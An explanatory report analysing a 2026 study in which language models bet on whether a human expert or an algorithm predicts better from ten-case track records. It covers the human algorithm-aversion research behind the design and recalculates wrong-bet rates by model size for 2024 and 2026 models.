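# How often language models bet on the less accurate of a human and an algorithm, and how model size affects the choice

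## What counts as a wrong bet, and where does the experiment come from?

People increasingly use language models for tasks where the model must decide whose advice to follow. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) turned that decision into a bet. A model reads past forecasts by a human expert and an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One of the two has been right far more often than the other. The model then has to bet money on one of them for the next case.

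A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. Here the prompt contains the forecasts, the outcomes and the request for a bet, and the model's written reply counts as its choice. Model size usually means the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Larger models tend to reason better but cost more to run, so many applications use small ones.

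A wrong bet is a bet on the weaker of two predictors, a human expert and an algorithm. The model sees each predictor's track record, a list of its ten past predictions with the actual outcomes. The stronger predictor is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 50%, which is no better than guessing because the forecasts are yes-or-no. The model never sees the labels "stronger" and "weaker".

Algorithm aversion means trusting or choosing an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm appreciation means trusting or choosing it more than its accuracy warrants. Aversion can lead to a wrong bet when the algorithm is the more accurate predictor, and appreciation can do so when the human is more accurate.

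### People who watched the algorithm make mistakes

The experiment comes from research on people. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually forecast better than experts, and that people often prefer the expert anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this preference and studied when it arises.

In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played the part of business school admissions officers. They had to forecast each student's eventual performance, as a percentile among classmates, from real application data such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. The algorithm was a statistical model that the researchers had built from the same kind of data.

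The experiment randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each how far off they had been. Another saw the algorithm's 15 forecasts and the true results instead. A third made their own forecasts and saw the algorithm's beside them. The last group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's would determine their pay for all of the next ten forecasts. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

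The counts below come from *An example data analysis*, which repeats the analysis of this first study on the researchers' own data.

| What participants saw before choosing | Participants | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 91 | 59 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 90 | 57 (63%) |
| The algorithm's forecasts | 90 | 23 (26%) |
| Both | 90 | 21 (23%) |

The share of participants who bet on the algorithm fell from nearly two thirds to about a quarter if they had watched it make forecasts. Seeing their own performance made almost no difference. The algorithm was the better bet because it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

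Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the algorithm outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people were less likely to choose the algorithm than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allow the comparison, but it was clear in a larger repeat of that study. Both of these studies used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

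Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people turn away from an algorithm that has just outperformed them because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after similar mistakes. They compare this to a driver who shrugs off her own bad detour but stops trusting a GPS that suggests one. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the algorithm was 3.04 among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.49 among those who had watched the algorithm. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed with practice. The loss of confidence in the algorithm statistically explained part of the shift in bets, while the researchers detected no such effect for confidence in the human.

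Losing some confidence was actually reasonable. People with no practice guessed that the algorithm would land within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, whereas the average payment implies that it managed about 18%. Those who watched it lowered their guess to 28%, which is closer to the truth. The trouble is that the correction was lopsided. People who saw both forecasters still credited themselves with hitting the target 32% of the time, when participants' real rate was about 14%. Stranger still, this group put the algorithm slightly ahead of themselves, at 37%, and 77% of them had bet on themselves. (They gave these estimates after betting, so it is hard to be sure what they believed at the moment of choice.)

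In the larger airline study, every group rated the algorithm as more likely than the human to be exactly right. This is evidence against another explanation Dietvorst and colleagues considered, that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human can make one.

In most of these studies people were betting on themselves, so ordinary overconfidence affected their choices. The fourth study removed this factor, which makes it the closest to a language model's situation. Each of 354 new participants saw everything that one person in the first study had seen, then chose between that person's forecasts and the algorithm's. People were more willing to bet on the algorithm against a stranger than against themselves, but seeing it make mistakes still made them less willing to choose it.

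The algorithm was the better forecaster in all five studies, so the studies could show when people wrongly preferred humans but not when they wrongly preferred algorithms.

### People who followed the algorithm more

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), but half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Someone who guesses 143, is advised 163 and settles on 153 scores 0.5.

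The average was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labeled as a human's. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and even for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Academic researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected the human label to produce the higher average.

The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was a person's own judgement. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from the earlier studies and let people choose whose forecast would set their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Professional experience also weakened the effect. A group of people working in US national security discounted advice from any source, and when the advice came from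 an algorithm, they were less accurate than members of the public who had listened to it.

That paper uses "appreciation" more loosely than the definition given earlier. Its participants gave an algorithm more weight than they gave other people, which doesn't mean they gave it too much. In a follow-up, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm's estimate drew on 314 earlier guesses, so the best policy, by the researchers' own reckoning, was to adopt it completely. People gave it an average weight of 0.34, so even those who "appreciated" the algorithm were underusing it by the standard of accuracy.

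The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues never showed participants a track record. In the 2015 admissions study, most people who had seen no forecasts also picked the algorithm. Far fewer people picked it after seeing it make mistakes.

### What a record does to the choice

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) complicates the idea that people simply punish algorithms for erring. Its 900 participants saw records of eight outcomes, each marked as a success or a failure, and said whether they would count on the ninth being a success. Everyone judged the same 24 records. Some participants read that these were an AI's predictions about share prices, others that they were a person's, and a third group that they were rolls of dice.

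When a record contained five or six successes instead of two or three, people's willingness to count on another success rose by 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The small gap between the human and the AI was statistically significant in a regression on the individual decisions, but not in a simple comparison of the two groups. If anything, people took a good record as slightly stronger evidence about a person than about an AI.

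Herold and colleagues then gave participants randomly assigned good or bad news about how well they had guessed, and let them choose an AI or a human as the source for one last round. Among those who had been judging an AI, 65% stayed with it after good news and 47% after bad. Among those who had been judging humans, 25% stayed after good news and 12% after bad. Bad news made people less likely to stay with either source, and the two drops did not differ significantly. This is a weak test of the 2015 finding, because the feedback was about the participants' guesses, not the forecaster's accuracy. In five of the six groups in this experiment, most people chose the AI.

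The size of the errors also matters. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned how far off an AI or a human forecaster had been, and the aversion disappeared as the AI's error shrank or the human's grew. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected the aversion to disappear at some point, but had not found that point. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which people relied on an algorithm more when they had information about its performance, but still less than they should have.

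These findings make it hard to predict how a person would bet when one record is 90% right and the other 50%. The 2015 studies suggest that people are somewhat reluctant to back an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it errs only one time in ten, but the later studies suggest that a gap this wide might overcome that reluctance.

### Why put the question to a language model?

One reason is that language models learn from text people wrote and may have picked up human attitudes to algorithms. It is an open question which ones they would have picked up, because the evidence about people is so divided.

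The other reason is practical. Developers now build systems in which a language model consults other software, reads human opinions and acts on one or the other. Bo and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses a treatment and can defer to a doctor or a specialised algorithm. If the system favours one kind of source regardless of how accurate each has been, patients get worse treatment, and the problem may go unnoticed because each choice looks defensible on its own.

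Bets on predictors with known records can reveal such a bias. If one predictor is right nine times in ten and the other is no better than chance, betting on the second is a mistake, and researchers can count how often a model makes it. They can also swap the records between the human and the algorithm, which lets them detect bets on a less accurate algorithm, an error the 2015 studies could not catch. By contrast, participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) discussed how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity, some with ChatGPT and some with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but nobody can call that preference a mistake because there is no correct amount to give.

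## What is the model shown, and what is it asked to do?

Bo and colleagues fit the whole bet into one short prompt. In the heart-disease version, the model is first told that the researchers have built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist to predict cardiovascular disease in patients at a local hospital. It then sees ten past cases, one per line, each with the algorithm's prediction, the cardiologist's prediction and the actual outcome. With no further information, the model has $100 to bet on either the cardiologist or the algorithm to get one more prediction right, and it loses the $100 if it doesn't bet. The prompt ends by asking for an answer in a fixed format, with a single field that must contain either "Cardiologist" or "Algorithm".

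The prompt gives no accuracy figures or running score, so the model has to compare twenty predictions with ten outcomes to see which predictor was right more often. The answer format leaves no room to write out a count, so a model that follows the instructions names its choice straight away, unless it is a newer model that can reason before replying. The format also has no option to abstain, but some replies pick neither predictor anyway, and these count as neutral answers.

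### One prompt, row by row

The heart-disease prompt is the only betting prompt that Bo and colleagues print in full. It comes from the strong-algorithm condition, in which the algorithm is the stronger predictor. The prompt uses 1.0 for disease and 0.0 for no disease, and the table below shows these as "yes" and "no". The last column was added for this report and isn't shown to the model.

| Patient | Algorithm predicted disease | Cardiologist predicted disease | Patient had disease | Who was right |
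|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | Algorithm |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | Algorithm |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | Both |
| 4 | no | yes | no | Algorithm |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | Both |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | Algorithm |
| 7 | no | no | no | Both |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | Both |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | Cardiologist |
| 10 | no | no | no | Both |

The algorithm was right about nine of the ten patients, missing the disease only in patient 9. The cardiologist was right about six, diagnosing disease in two patients who didn't have it (1 and 4) and missing it in two who did (2 and 6). Six is a poor score, because predicting disease for every patient would also have scored six.

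In five of the table's ten cases, both predictors were right, so those cases don't show which is more accurate. In the other five they disagreed, and the algorithm was right four times. The sample reply printed with the prompt bets on the algorithm, which is the correct choice.

The cardiologist's score doesn't quite match the design, which sets the weaker predictor's accuracy at 50%, or five out of ten. The researchers may have given each prediction a 50% chance of being right, in which case the predictor would score exactly five only about 25% of the time and six or more about 38% of the time. Or the printed prompt may be just an illustration, and the real records always had exactly nine correct for the stronger predictor and five for the weaker one. The paper doesn't settle this, and it makes a small difference to how clear the evidence was.

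### What changes from one prompt to the next

In half of the trials, called the strong-human condition, the human expert is the stronger predictor. A model that always bet on the algorithm, regardless of the records, would be right in every strong-algorithm trial but wrong in every strong-human trial. A model that bet according to the records would do equally well in both conditions.

The researchers also randomised whether the prompt presents the human or the algorithm first. Language models can be sensitive to the order of options, so if the order were fixed, a tendency to pick the first option could look like a preference for algorithms.

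The experiment uses six tasks, each with its own human expert.

| What the predictors forecast | Human expert |
|---|---|
| Airport traffic | Air traffic controller |
| Student performance | Admissions officer |
| Heart disease | Cardiologist |
| Recidivism (whether an offender will reoffend) | Probation officer |
| Romantic partners | Matchmaker |
| Film ratings | Film critic |

The airport traffic and student performance tasks come from the 2015 experiments on people. The other four come from a 2019 study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, who asked people how much they would trust a human or an algorithm with a range of tasks. Bo and colleagues picked tasks for which real datasets exist, so that someone could plausibly have trained an algorithm on them. But they set the accuracies themselves, so the records don't describe real cardiologists or matchmakers.

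The forecasts are also simpler than those in the 2015 admissions study, where people saw percentiles and could judge how far off each forecast was. The models are shown only yes-or-no outcomes, so every mistake is the same size and the two predictors differ only in how many predictions they get right.

### Which models placed the bets

Bo and colleagues ran the experiment on eight models in mid-2024 and on six newer ones in January 2026. Both sets contain pairs of models from one developer's family, a smaller and a larger one. (The paper calls the larger one "complex".)

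| Tested | Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Mid-2024 | Meta Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Mid-2024 | Meta Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Mid-2024 | Anthropic Claude 3 | Haiku | Sonnet |
| January 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic Claude 4.5 | Haiku | Sonnet |
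| January 2026 | Meta Llama 4 | Scout | Maverick |

"Smaller" and "larger" only compare the two models in a pair. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, counts as a larger model even though Claude 3 Opus is bigger. The Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs give the cleanest comparison of size, because their parameter counts are known and differ nearly ninefold. The two Llama 4 models each use 17 billion parameters at a time, but Maverick has many more in total.

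In 2024, each of the eight models answered 200 prompts on each of the six tasks, 100 per condition, for a total of 9,600 bets. Repeating a prompt is useful because a language model's replies are partly random. The researchers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.3. At a temperature of 0, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, and higher values give less likely words more of a chance. At 0.3, which is fairly low, a model would nearly always pick an answer that was clearly more likely than the other. A second setting, top-p, was 0.99, which excludes only the least likely words.

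The six newer models can't all have run with these settings. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini return an error if a request includes temperature or top-p. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept one of the two settings but not both. Bo and colleagues give the exact version of each newer model but not the settings they used.

Temperature probably matters less than reasoning. The GPT-5 models can work through a problem in text before they reply, and can count correct predictions there. The Claude 4.5 models can do this too, but only if the user switches it on. Any change between the 2024 and 2026 results could therefore come partly from how the models were run.

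### How clear is the evidence?

A bet can fairly be called wrong only if the records make it reasonably clear which predictor is better. Bo and colleagues don't calculate how clear the records make this, so the figures below come from applying standard probability theory to their design.

A record could mislead even a perfect reader if the weaker predictor got lucky. Suppose the researchers drew every prediction independently, with a 90% chance of being right for the stronger predictor and 50% for the weaker. For each score the stronger predictor might get, the table gives the chance of that score times the chance that the weaker predictor does at least as well.

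| Stronger predictor's score | Chance of that score | Chance that the weaker one matches or beats it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 1.1% | 0.42% |
| 8 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 1.06% |
| 7 | 5.7% | 17.2% | 0.99% |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 41% on average | 0.52% |

The products add up to about 3%. Ties make up 2.2%, and the weaker predictor comes out ahead in 0.8% of records. A model that always bet on the predictor with the better record, and guessed when the records tied, would bet wrong about 2% of the time. If every record had exactly nine and five correct, it would never bet wrong. Luck in the records can therefore explain occasional wrong bets, but not a high rate of them.

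The model, however, sees one pair of records and doesn't know how the researchers made them. Ten cases is a small sample, so a predictor that got nine right might just have been lucky. How sure should a reader be that it is the better of the two?

That depends on what the reader believed beforehand. A simple starting point is to have no opinion, which means treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each predictor. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The records then make some accuracies more plausible than others:

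- Call the first predictor's true accuracy p. After nine correct predictions and one mistake, the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to p⁹(1 − p), the chance of getting that record if p is the true accuracy. The most plausible value is 90%.
- Call the second predictor's true accuracy q. After five correct and five mistakes, the plausibility of each value is proportional to q⁵(1 − q)⁵, which peaks at 50%.
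- For any given q, the chance that p is lower works out as 11q¹⁰ − 10q¹¹. If q is 50%, that chance is only 0.6%. If q is 70%, it is 11%.
- Averaging this chance over all values of q, weighted by their plausibility, gives the probability that the second predictor is really the better one. In symbols it is the integral from 0 to 1 of 2772 q⁵(1 − q)⁵ × (11q¹⁰ − 10q¹¹), where 2772 makes the weights add up to one. The result is 0.032.

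So there is about a 97% chance that the first predictor is truly better, or odds of roughly 30 to 1. The general formula in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) gives the same answer. Miller wrote it for tests that compare two success rates, such as the share of visitors who buy something on each of two versions of a website.

A reader who knew how the experiment worked could be far more certain. Suppose the reader knows that one predictor is 90% accurate and the other 50%, and that each is equally likely to be the human or the algorithm. Only two explanations of the records are then possible:

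- If the first predictor is the 90% one, the chance of seeing exactly these two records is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 for the first, times 0.5¹⁰ for the second.
- If the second predictor is the 90% one, the chance is 0.5¹⁰ for the first, times 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ for the second.

Dividing the first chance by the second cancels the 0.5¹⁰ and leaves 0.9⁴ / 0.1⁴, which is 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each extra correct prediction one predictor has over the other multiplies the odds in its favour by nine.

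The printed heart-disease prompt, with nine against six, is a somewhat harder case.

| Correct predictions | Odds for a reader with no prior opinion | Odds for a reader who knows the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 against 5 | about 30 to 1 (97%) | 6,561 to 1 |
| 9 against 6 | about 12 to 1 (93%) | 729 to 1 |

The middle column is the fairer standard, because nobody tells the model about the 90% and the 50%. Even that column may slightly overstate the evidence for the algorithm, because it treats the two records as unrelated, although both predictors judged the same ten patients. A more cautious reader could look only at the five patients they disagreed about. The algorithm was right about four of them. With no prior opinion about which predictor tends to be right when they disagree, the probability that the algorithm is the better one is 57/64, or 89%. Odds of about 8 to 1 are still a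 strong reason to back the algorithm.

A reader who was already very confident in cardiologists might reasonably stick with one after ten cases. But if one predictor got nine of the ten right and the other got five, they would need to have started with odds of about 30 to 1 that the second was better just to end up undecided.

### Why caution is no reason to pick the weaker predictor

A bet can sometimes reflect how much risk a person will accept instead of what they believe. That isn't possible here as long as a correct bet pays the same whichever predictor the model chose. The prompt doesn't state what a win pays, but nothing in it suggests that the payoffs differ.

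With equal stakes, the two bets differ only in their chance of winning. If p is that chance, and U(win) and U(lose) are how much the bettor values winning and losing, a bet is worth U(lose) + p × [U(win) − U(lose)]. The bracketed term is positive for anyone who would rather win than lose, so a higher p always makes the bet better. Cautious and reckless bettors should therefore both choose the predictor that is more likely to be right, even though they value winning and losing differently.

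For a reader with no prior opinion, the chance that a predictor gets the next case right is the number of correct predictions plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. This gives 83% (10/12) for a predictor that got nine of ten cases right, and 50% (6/12) for one that got five right. Refusing to bet is worse than betting on either, because it loses the $100 for certain.

Unequal prizes would spoil the test. Suppose a correct bet on the 90% predictor won $100, a correct bet on the 50% predictor won $300, and a losing bet cost $100 either way. Betting on the 90% predictor would then earn $80 on average, and betting on the 50% predictor would earn $100. A bettor who cared only about the average would pick the 50% predictor, a cautious one might pick the 90% predictor, and neither would be making a mistake. If both prizes were $100, betting on the 90% predictor would still earn $80 on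 average, but betting on the 50% predictor would earn nothing.

The researchers count a bet as correct if it backs the predictor with the better chance of being right, whether or not that predictor gets the next case right. The weaker predictor is right half the time, so a bet on it could easily win the money and still count as wrong.

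## How often do models bet on the weaker predictor?

In mid-2024, smaller models bet on the weaker predictor in about 69% of trials when the human was stronger and about 22% when the algorithm was stronger. For larger models, the rates were about 32% and 3%. By January 2026, the rates had fallen to about 7% and 2% for newer smaller models and about 3.5% and 0.4% for newer larger ones.

These percentages are this report's own calculation, based on two regressions that Bo and colleagues published, one for each year. The regressions estimate how the chance of a correct bet depends on the model's size and on which predictor is stronger. We converted those estimates to percentages because Bo and colleagues chart how often each model bet correctly but give exact numbers for only a few tasks and models.

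### From log-odds to percentages

The regressions use a scale called log-odds. If p is the chance of a correct bet, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that bets correctly 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. At 50% the log-odds are 0, and below 50% they are negative.

Statisticians like this scale because they can add several effects without getting a probability above 100% or below 0%. Log-odds of x convert to a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where e is about 2.718.

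Each regression has four numbers to add up.

| | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start here (smaller model, human stronger) | −0.78 | 2.65 |
| Add if the algorithm is stronger | 2.04 | 1.46 |
| Add if the model is the larger of its pair | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Add if both are true | 0.58 | 0.67 |

For a larger model in 2024, when the human is the stronger predictor, the log-odds of a correct bet are −0.78 + 1.52 = 0.74. The chance of a correct bet is therefore 1/(1 + e^−0.74) = 1/1.477, or 68%, so the model bets wrongly 32% of the time. The same steps give the other rates.

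| Model | Stronger predictor | Log-odds of a correct bet, 2024 | Wrong bets, 2024 | Log-odds of a correct bet, 2026 | Wrong bets, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | −0.78 | 69% | 2.65 | 7% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 1.26 | 22% | 4.11 | 2% |
| Larger | Human | 0.74 | 32% | 3.31 | 3.5% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 3.36 | 3% | 5.44 | 0.4% |

On average across the two conditions, smaller models bet on the less accurate predictor about 45% of the time in 2024, and larger models did so about 18% of the time. In 2026, the rates were about 4% for smaller models and 2% for larger ones.

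These rates are estimates for a typical task, not counts of actual bets. The regression allows the six tasks to differ, and its coefficients describe the middle of their range. Converting that middle value to a percentage gives a different result from averaging the tasks' percentages. Suppose a model's log-odds of betting correctly were 1 on one task and 5 on another. The midpoint, 3, converts to 5% wrong bets, but the actual rates would be 27% and 1%, which average 14%. When most bets are correct, the typical-task estimate tends to be lower than the true average, so the 2026 rates in the table may be somewhat too low.

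A second regression, which covers only the strong-human condition, provides a partial check on the 2024 figures. It estimates that smaller models bet on the algorithm 68% of the time, almost the same as before, and that larger models do so 26% of the time instead of 32%. The two sets of estimates needn't match exactly, since the second regression uses only half of the trials, but it's safer to say that larger models bet wrong between a quarter and a third of the time when the human was stronger.

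### Did the models usually pick the worse algorithm?

According to the study's abstract, language models "disproportionately choose the algorithm, even when it performs demonstrably worse". "Disproportionately" here means more often than the records justify, which is true of the 2024 models as a group, but it is easy to misread as "most of the time".

When the human was the stronger predictor, the smaller 2024 models bet on the algorithm in roughly two trials out of three, and the larger ones did so in a minority of trials. The average of the two groups was almost exactly 50%, about the same as a coin toss. The 2024 models did much better when the algorithm was stronger, and about two thirds of all their bets were correct.

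The abstract also describes only the eight models from 2024, not the newer ones, which nearly always bet on the stronger predictor, whether it was the human or the algorithm.

### Results by task

For three of the six tasks, Bo and colleagues report the raw shares of replies in which the 2024 models chose the human or the algorithm. These shares combine all eight models and both conditions. A model that always bet on the stronger predictor would choose the algorithm exactly 50% of the time.

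The models chose the algorithm most often on student performance (69.9% of trials) and recidivism (69.6%). They chose it least often on heart disease, with 52.8% for the algorithm, 34.6% for the cardiologist and 12.6% neutral answers. Excluding the neutral answers, the algorithm still received about 60% of the heart disease bets.

These shares also give a minimum rate of wrong bets, without any regression. On student performance, the algorithm was the stronger predictor in half of the trials, so at most 50 of the 69.9 percentage points bet on the algorithm can be correct. The other 19.9 points must be bets on the algorithm when the admissions officer was stronger. The officer was stronger in half of the trials, so the models bet wrong in at least about 40% of those trials. The true figure is higher if they ever bet on the officer when the algorithm was stronger. For heart disease, the same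 reasoning gives a minimum of only about 6%, which is too low to be informative.

It isn't obvious why the tasks rank in this order. People tend to trust algorithms more on tasks they consider objective. *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?* (Bo, Mok and colleagues, 2024) uses objectivity ratings from earlier research, in which diagnosing a disease scored 77 out of 100, predicting student performance 52 and predicting recidivism 45. If the models had followed the human pattern, they should have favored the algorithm most on heart disease.

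The order may also depend heavily on the set-up. That 2024 paper, a forerunner of the main study, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in a closer copy of the 2015 experiments on people. The model sometimes chose between the algorithm and a human expert. The table shows how often it chose the algorithm over the expert in the groups that had seen the algorithm's forecasts.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the algorithm over the expert |
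|---|---|
| Film ratings | 72% |
| Airport traffic | 68% |
| Student performance | 60% |
| Heart disease | 24% |
| Recidivism | 11% |

Recidivism was among the tasks where models most favoured the algorithm in the main study, but here GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always sided with the probation officer. These percentages don't measure how often models bet on the weaker predictor, because the forecasts came from real statistical models and the accuracies weren't fixed at 90% and 50%. But they make it hard to believe that a model has one stable attitude to algorithms in criminal justice.

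### Results by model

Bo and colleagues compare individual models using relative risk, which here is the chance of a correct bet when the algorithm is stronger divided by the chance when the human is stronger. If a model bets correctly in 87 of 100 trials where the algorithm is stronger and 50 of 100 where the human is stronger, its relative risk is 87/50, or 1.74. A value above 1 means that the model bets correctly more often when the algorithm is the stronger predictor.

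Eight models and six tasks make 48 pairs. The relative risk was significantly above 1 in 35 pairs, significantly below 1 in three, and not significantly different from 1 in ten. If no model had a preference, 48 tests at the usual 5% threshold would give only two or three significant results, so chance can't explain 35.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, both Llama 3 models and both Claude 3 models account for 30 of those 35 pairs, because each did significantly better on all six tasks when the algorithm was stronger. The other three models, GPT-4 Turbo and the two Llama 3.1 models, did significantly better with a stronger algorithm in only five of their 18 pairs, and with a stronger human in three.

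GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B both had a relative risk near 1, meaning that neither consistently favoured the algorithm, but they behaved very differently. GPT-4 Turbo generally chose the stronger predictor when it chose one at all. According to Bo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B chose at random, which would make about half of its bets wrong. Of the two, only GPT-4 Turbo would be useful for deciding which predictor to believe.

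A model can have a relative risk above 1 even if it usually bets on the better predictor in both conditions. For example, a model that was right in 96% of strong-algorithm trials and 75% of strong-human trials would have a relative risk of 1.28. Bo and colleagues overlook this when they take the 35 pairs as a sign that most models would choose a worse-performing algorithm over a human expert.

For the two Claude 3 models, the relative risk ranged from 1.28 to 66.34, with a median of 1.74. Because no model can be right in more than 100% of strong-algorithm trials, a relative risk of 66.34 means that the model was right in at most 1/66.34, or 1.5%, of strong-human trials. The table applies this calculation to the published figures.

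| Model | Task | Published result | Wrong bets when the human was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Recidivism | Always chose the algorithm | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Recidivism | Relative risk 66.34 | At least 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | Student performance | Relative risk 18.09 | At least 94% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Romantic partners | Relative risk 1.28 | At least 22% |

Haiku often bet on the weaker predictor across the six tasks combined, not only on recidivism. It rated the human as more trustworthy than the algorithm 8.52 times as often as it bet on the human. Since it can't have rated the human higher in more than 100% of trials, it bet on the human in at most 12% of them. The human was stronger in 50% of trials, so Haiku must have bet wrong in at least three quarters of the trials where the human was stronger.

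The 69% figure for smaller models averages very different behaviour. On some tasks, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku chose the algorithm almost regardless of the records, while Llama 3.1 8B bet on the human slightly more than half the time.

### Do the 2026 models still favour the algorithm?

The clearest change between the two rounds is that wrong bets became rare. When the human was the more accurate predictor, smaller models made about one correct bet for every two wrong ones in 2024, and about 14 correct bets for every wrong one in 2026.

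It is less clear whether the preference for the algorithm survived. In the 2026 regression, the estimated preference is 1.46 on the log-odds scale, with a p-value of 0.06. If there were no preference, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance. This result does not show that the preference has gone, or that there is a 94% chance it is real.

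The p-value can be turned into a rough 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data don't rule out at the usual threshold. It runs from about −0.1 to 3.0. That includes zero, but it also includes 2.04, the estimate for 2024. On this scale the preference could have vanished, shrunk or stayed the same. (Strictly, the 0.06 applies to the smaller models. The estimate for the larger ones is 1.46 + 0.67 = 2.13, and Bo and colleagues give no p-value for that sum.)

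The interval is surprisingly wide for an experiment of this size. If the 2026 models answered as many prompts as the 2024 ones, and every bet were independent, a gap between 7% and 2% would be far too big to be due to chance. The published uncertainty is nearly four times what that calculation gives, most likely because the gap varied a lot from task to task and six tasks are too few to estimate the average precisely.

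Even if the preference is as strong as before in log-odds, it now causes far fewer wrong bets. An increase of 1.46 in log-odds takes a model from 50% correct to 81%, but takes one that is already 93% correct only to 98%. In 2024, smaller models bet wrong 46 percentage points more often when the human was the stronger predictor than when the algorithm was. In 2026 the difference was about 5 points.

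Some of the larger models' remaining preference for the algorithm could be harmless. If the researchers drew each prediction at random, about 2.2% of trials should have tied records and 0.8% should have misleading ones. A model that counted perfectly but always picked the algorithm in a tie would then bet wrong in 3.0% of strong-human trials and 0.8% of strong-algorithm trials. The estimates for the newer larger models are close to this, at 3.5% and 0.4%. Picking the algorithm in a tie is still a preference, but it doesn't go against the evidence. This explanation fails if the two records always had exactly nine and five correct predictions, because there would then be no ties.

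### What about models released later in 2026?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the bet with models released after January 2026, so the January figures are the latest wrong-bet rates. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 address related questions.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 21 models play a manager who assigns projects to either a human or an AI worker. The prompt stated how much more accurate one worker would be (up to 35 points) and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. Picking the less accurate worker wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a manager may reasonably care whether staff enjoy their jobs.

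When the prompt described a project as high-stakes, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. In some cases the human was more accurate but would dislike the work, and in others the AI was more accurate but the human would have enjoyed it. Some of the accuracy gaps were as small as five points. Any preference these models had for humans or for AI was therefore too weak to outweigh even a small difference in accuracy. However, the models didn't have to work out the difference from a track record, where a miscount could lead to a wrong bet.

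In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) had models learn from a partner's results. Seven models went through 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to hand over a job, pay to check the partner's work or take over. The researchers specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. The models' average accuracy ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

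The smaller models in the January 2026 bets, including Haiku 4.5, almost always chose correctly. Haiku 4.5's lower score here probably reflects harder decisions more than a failure to notice which partner is reliable. Many of the errors in this study came from paying for checks that weren't worth the price. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check. Chu and Huang did not compare human partners with algorithmic ones, so their error rates can't show whether newer models still favour algorithms.

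## Do smaller models bet wrong more often, and is it bias or confusion?

Smaller models bet wrong more often than larger ones in both rounds of the experiment. This seems to be mainly confusion, since their bets depend less on which predictor has the better record. The larger models favoured the algorithm at least as strongly on the log-odds scale, so bias doesn't explain the gap.

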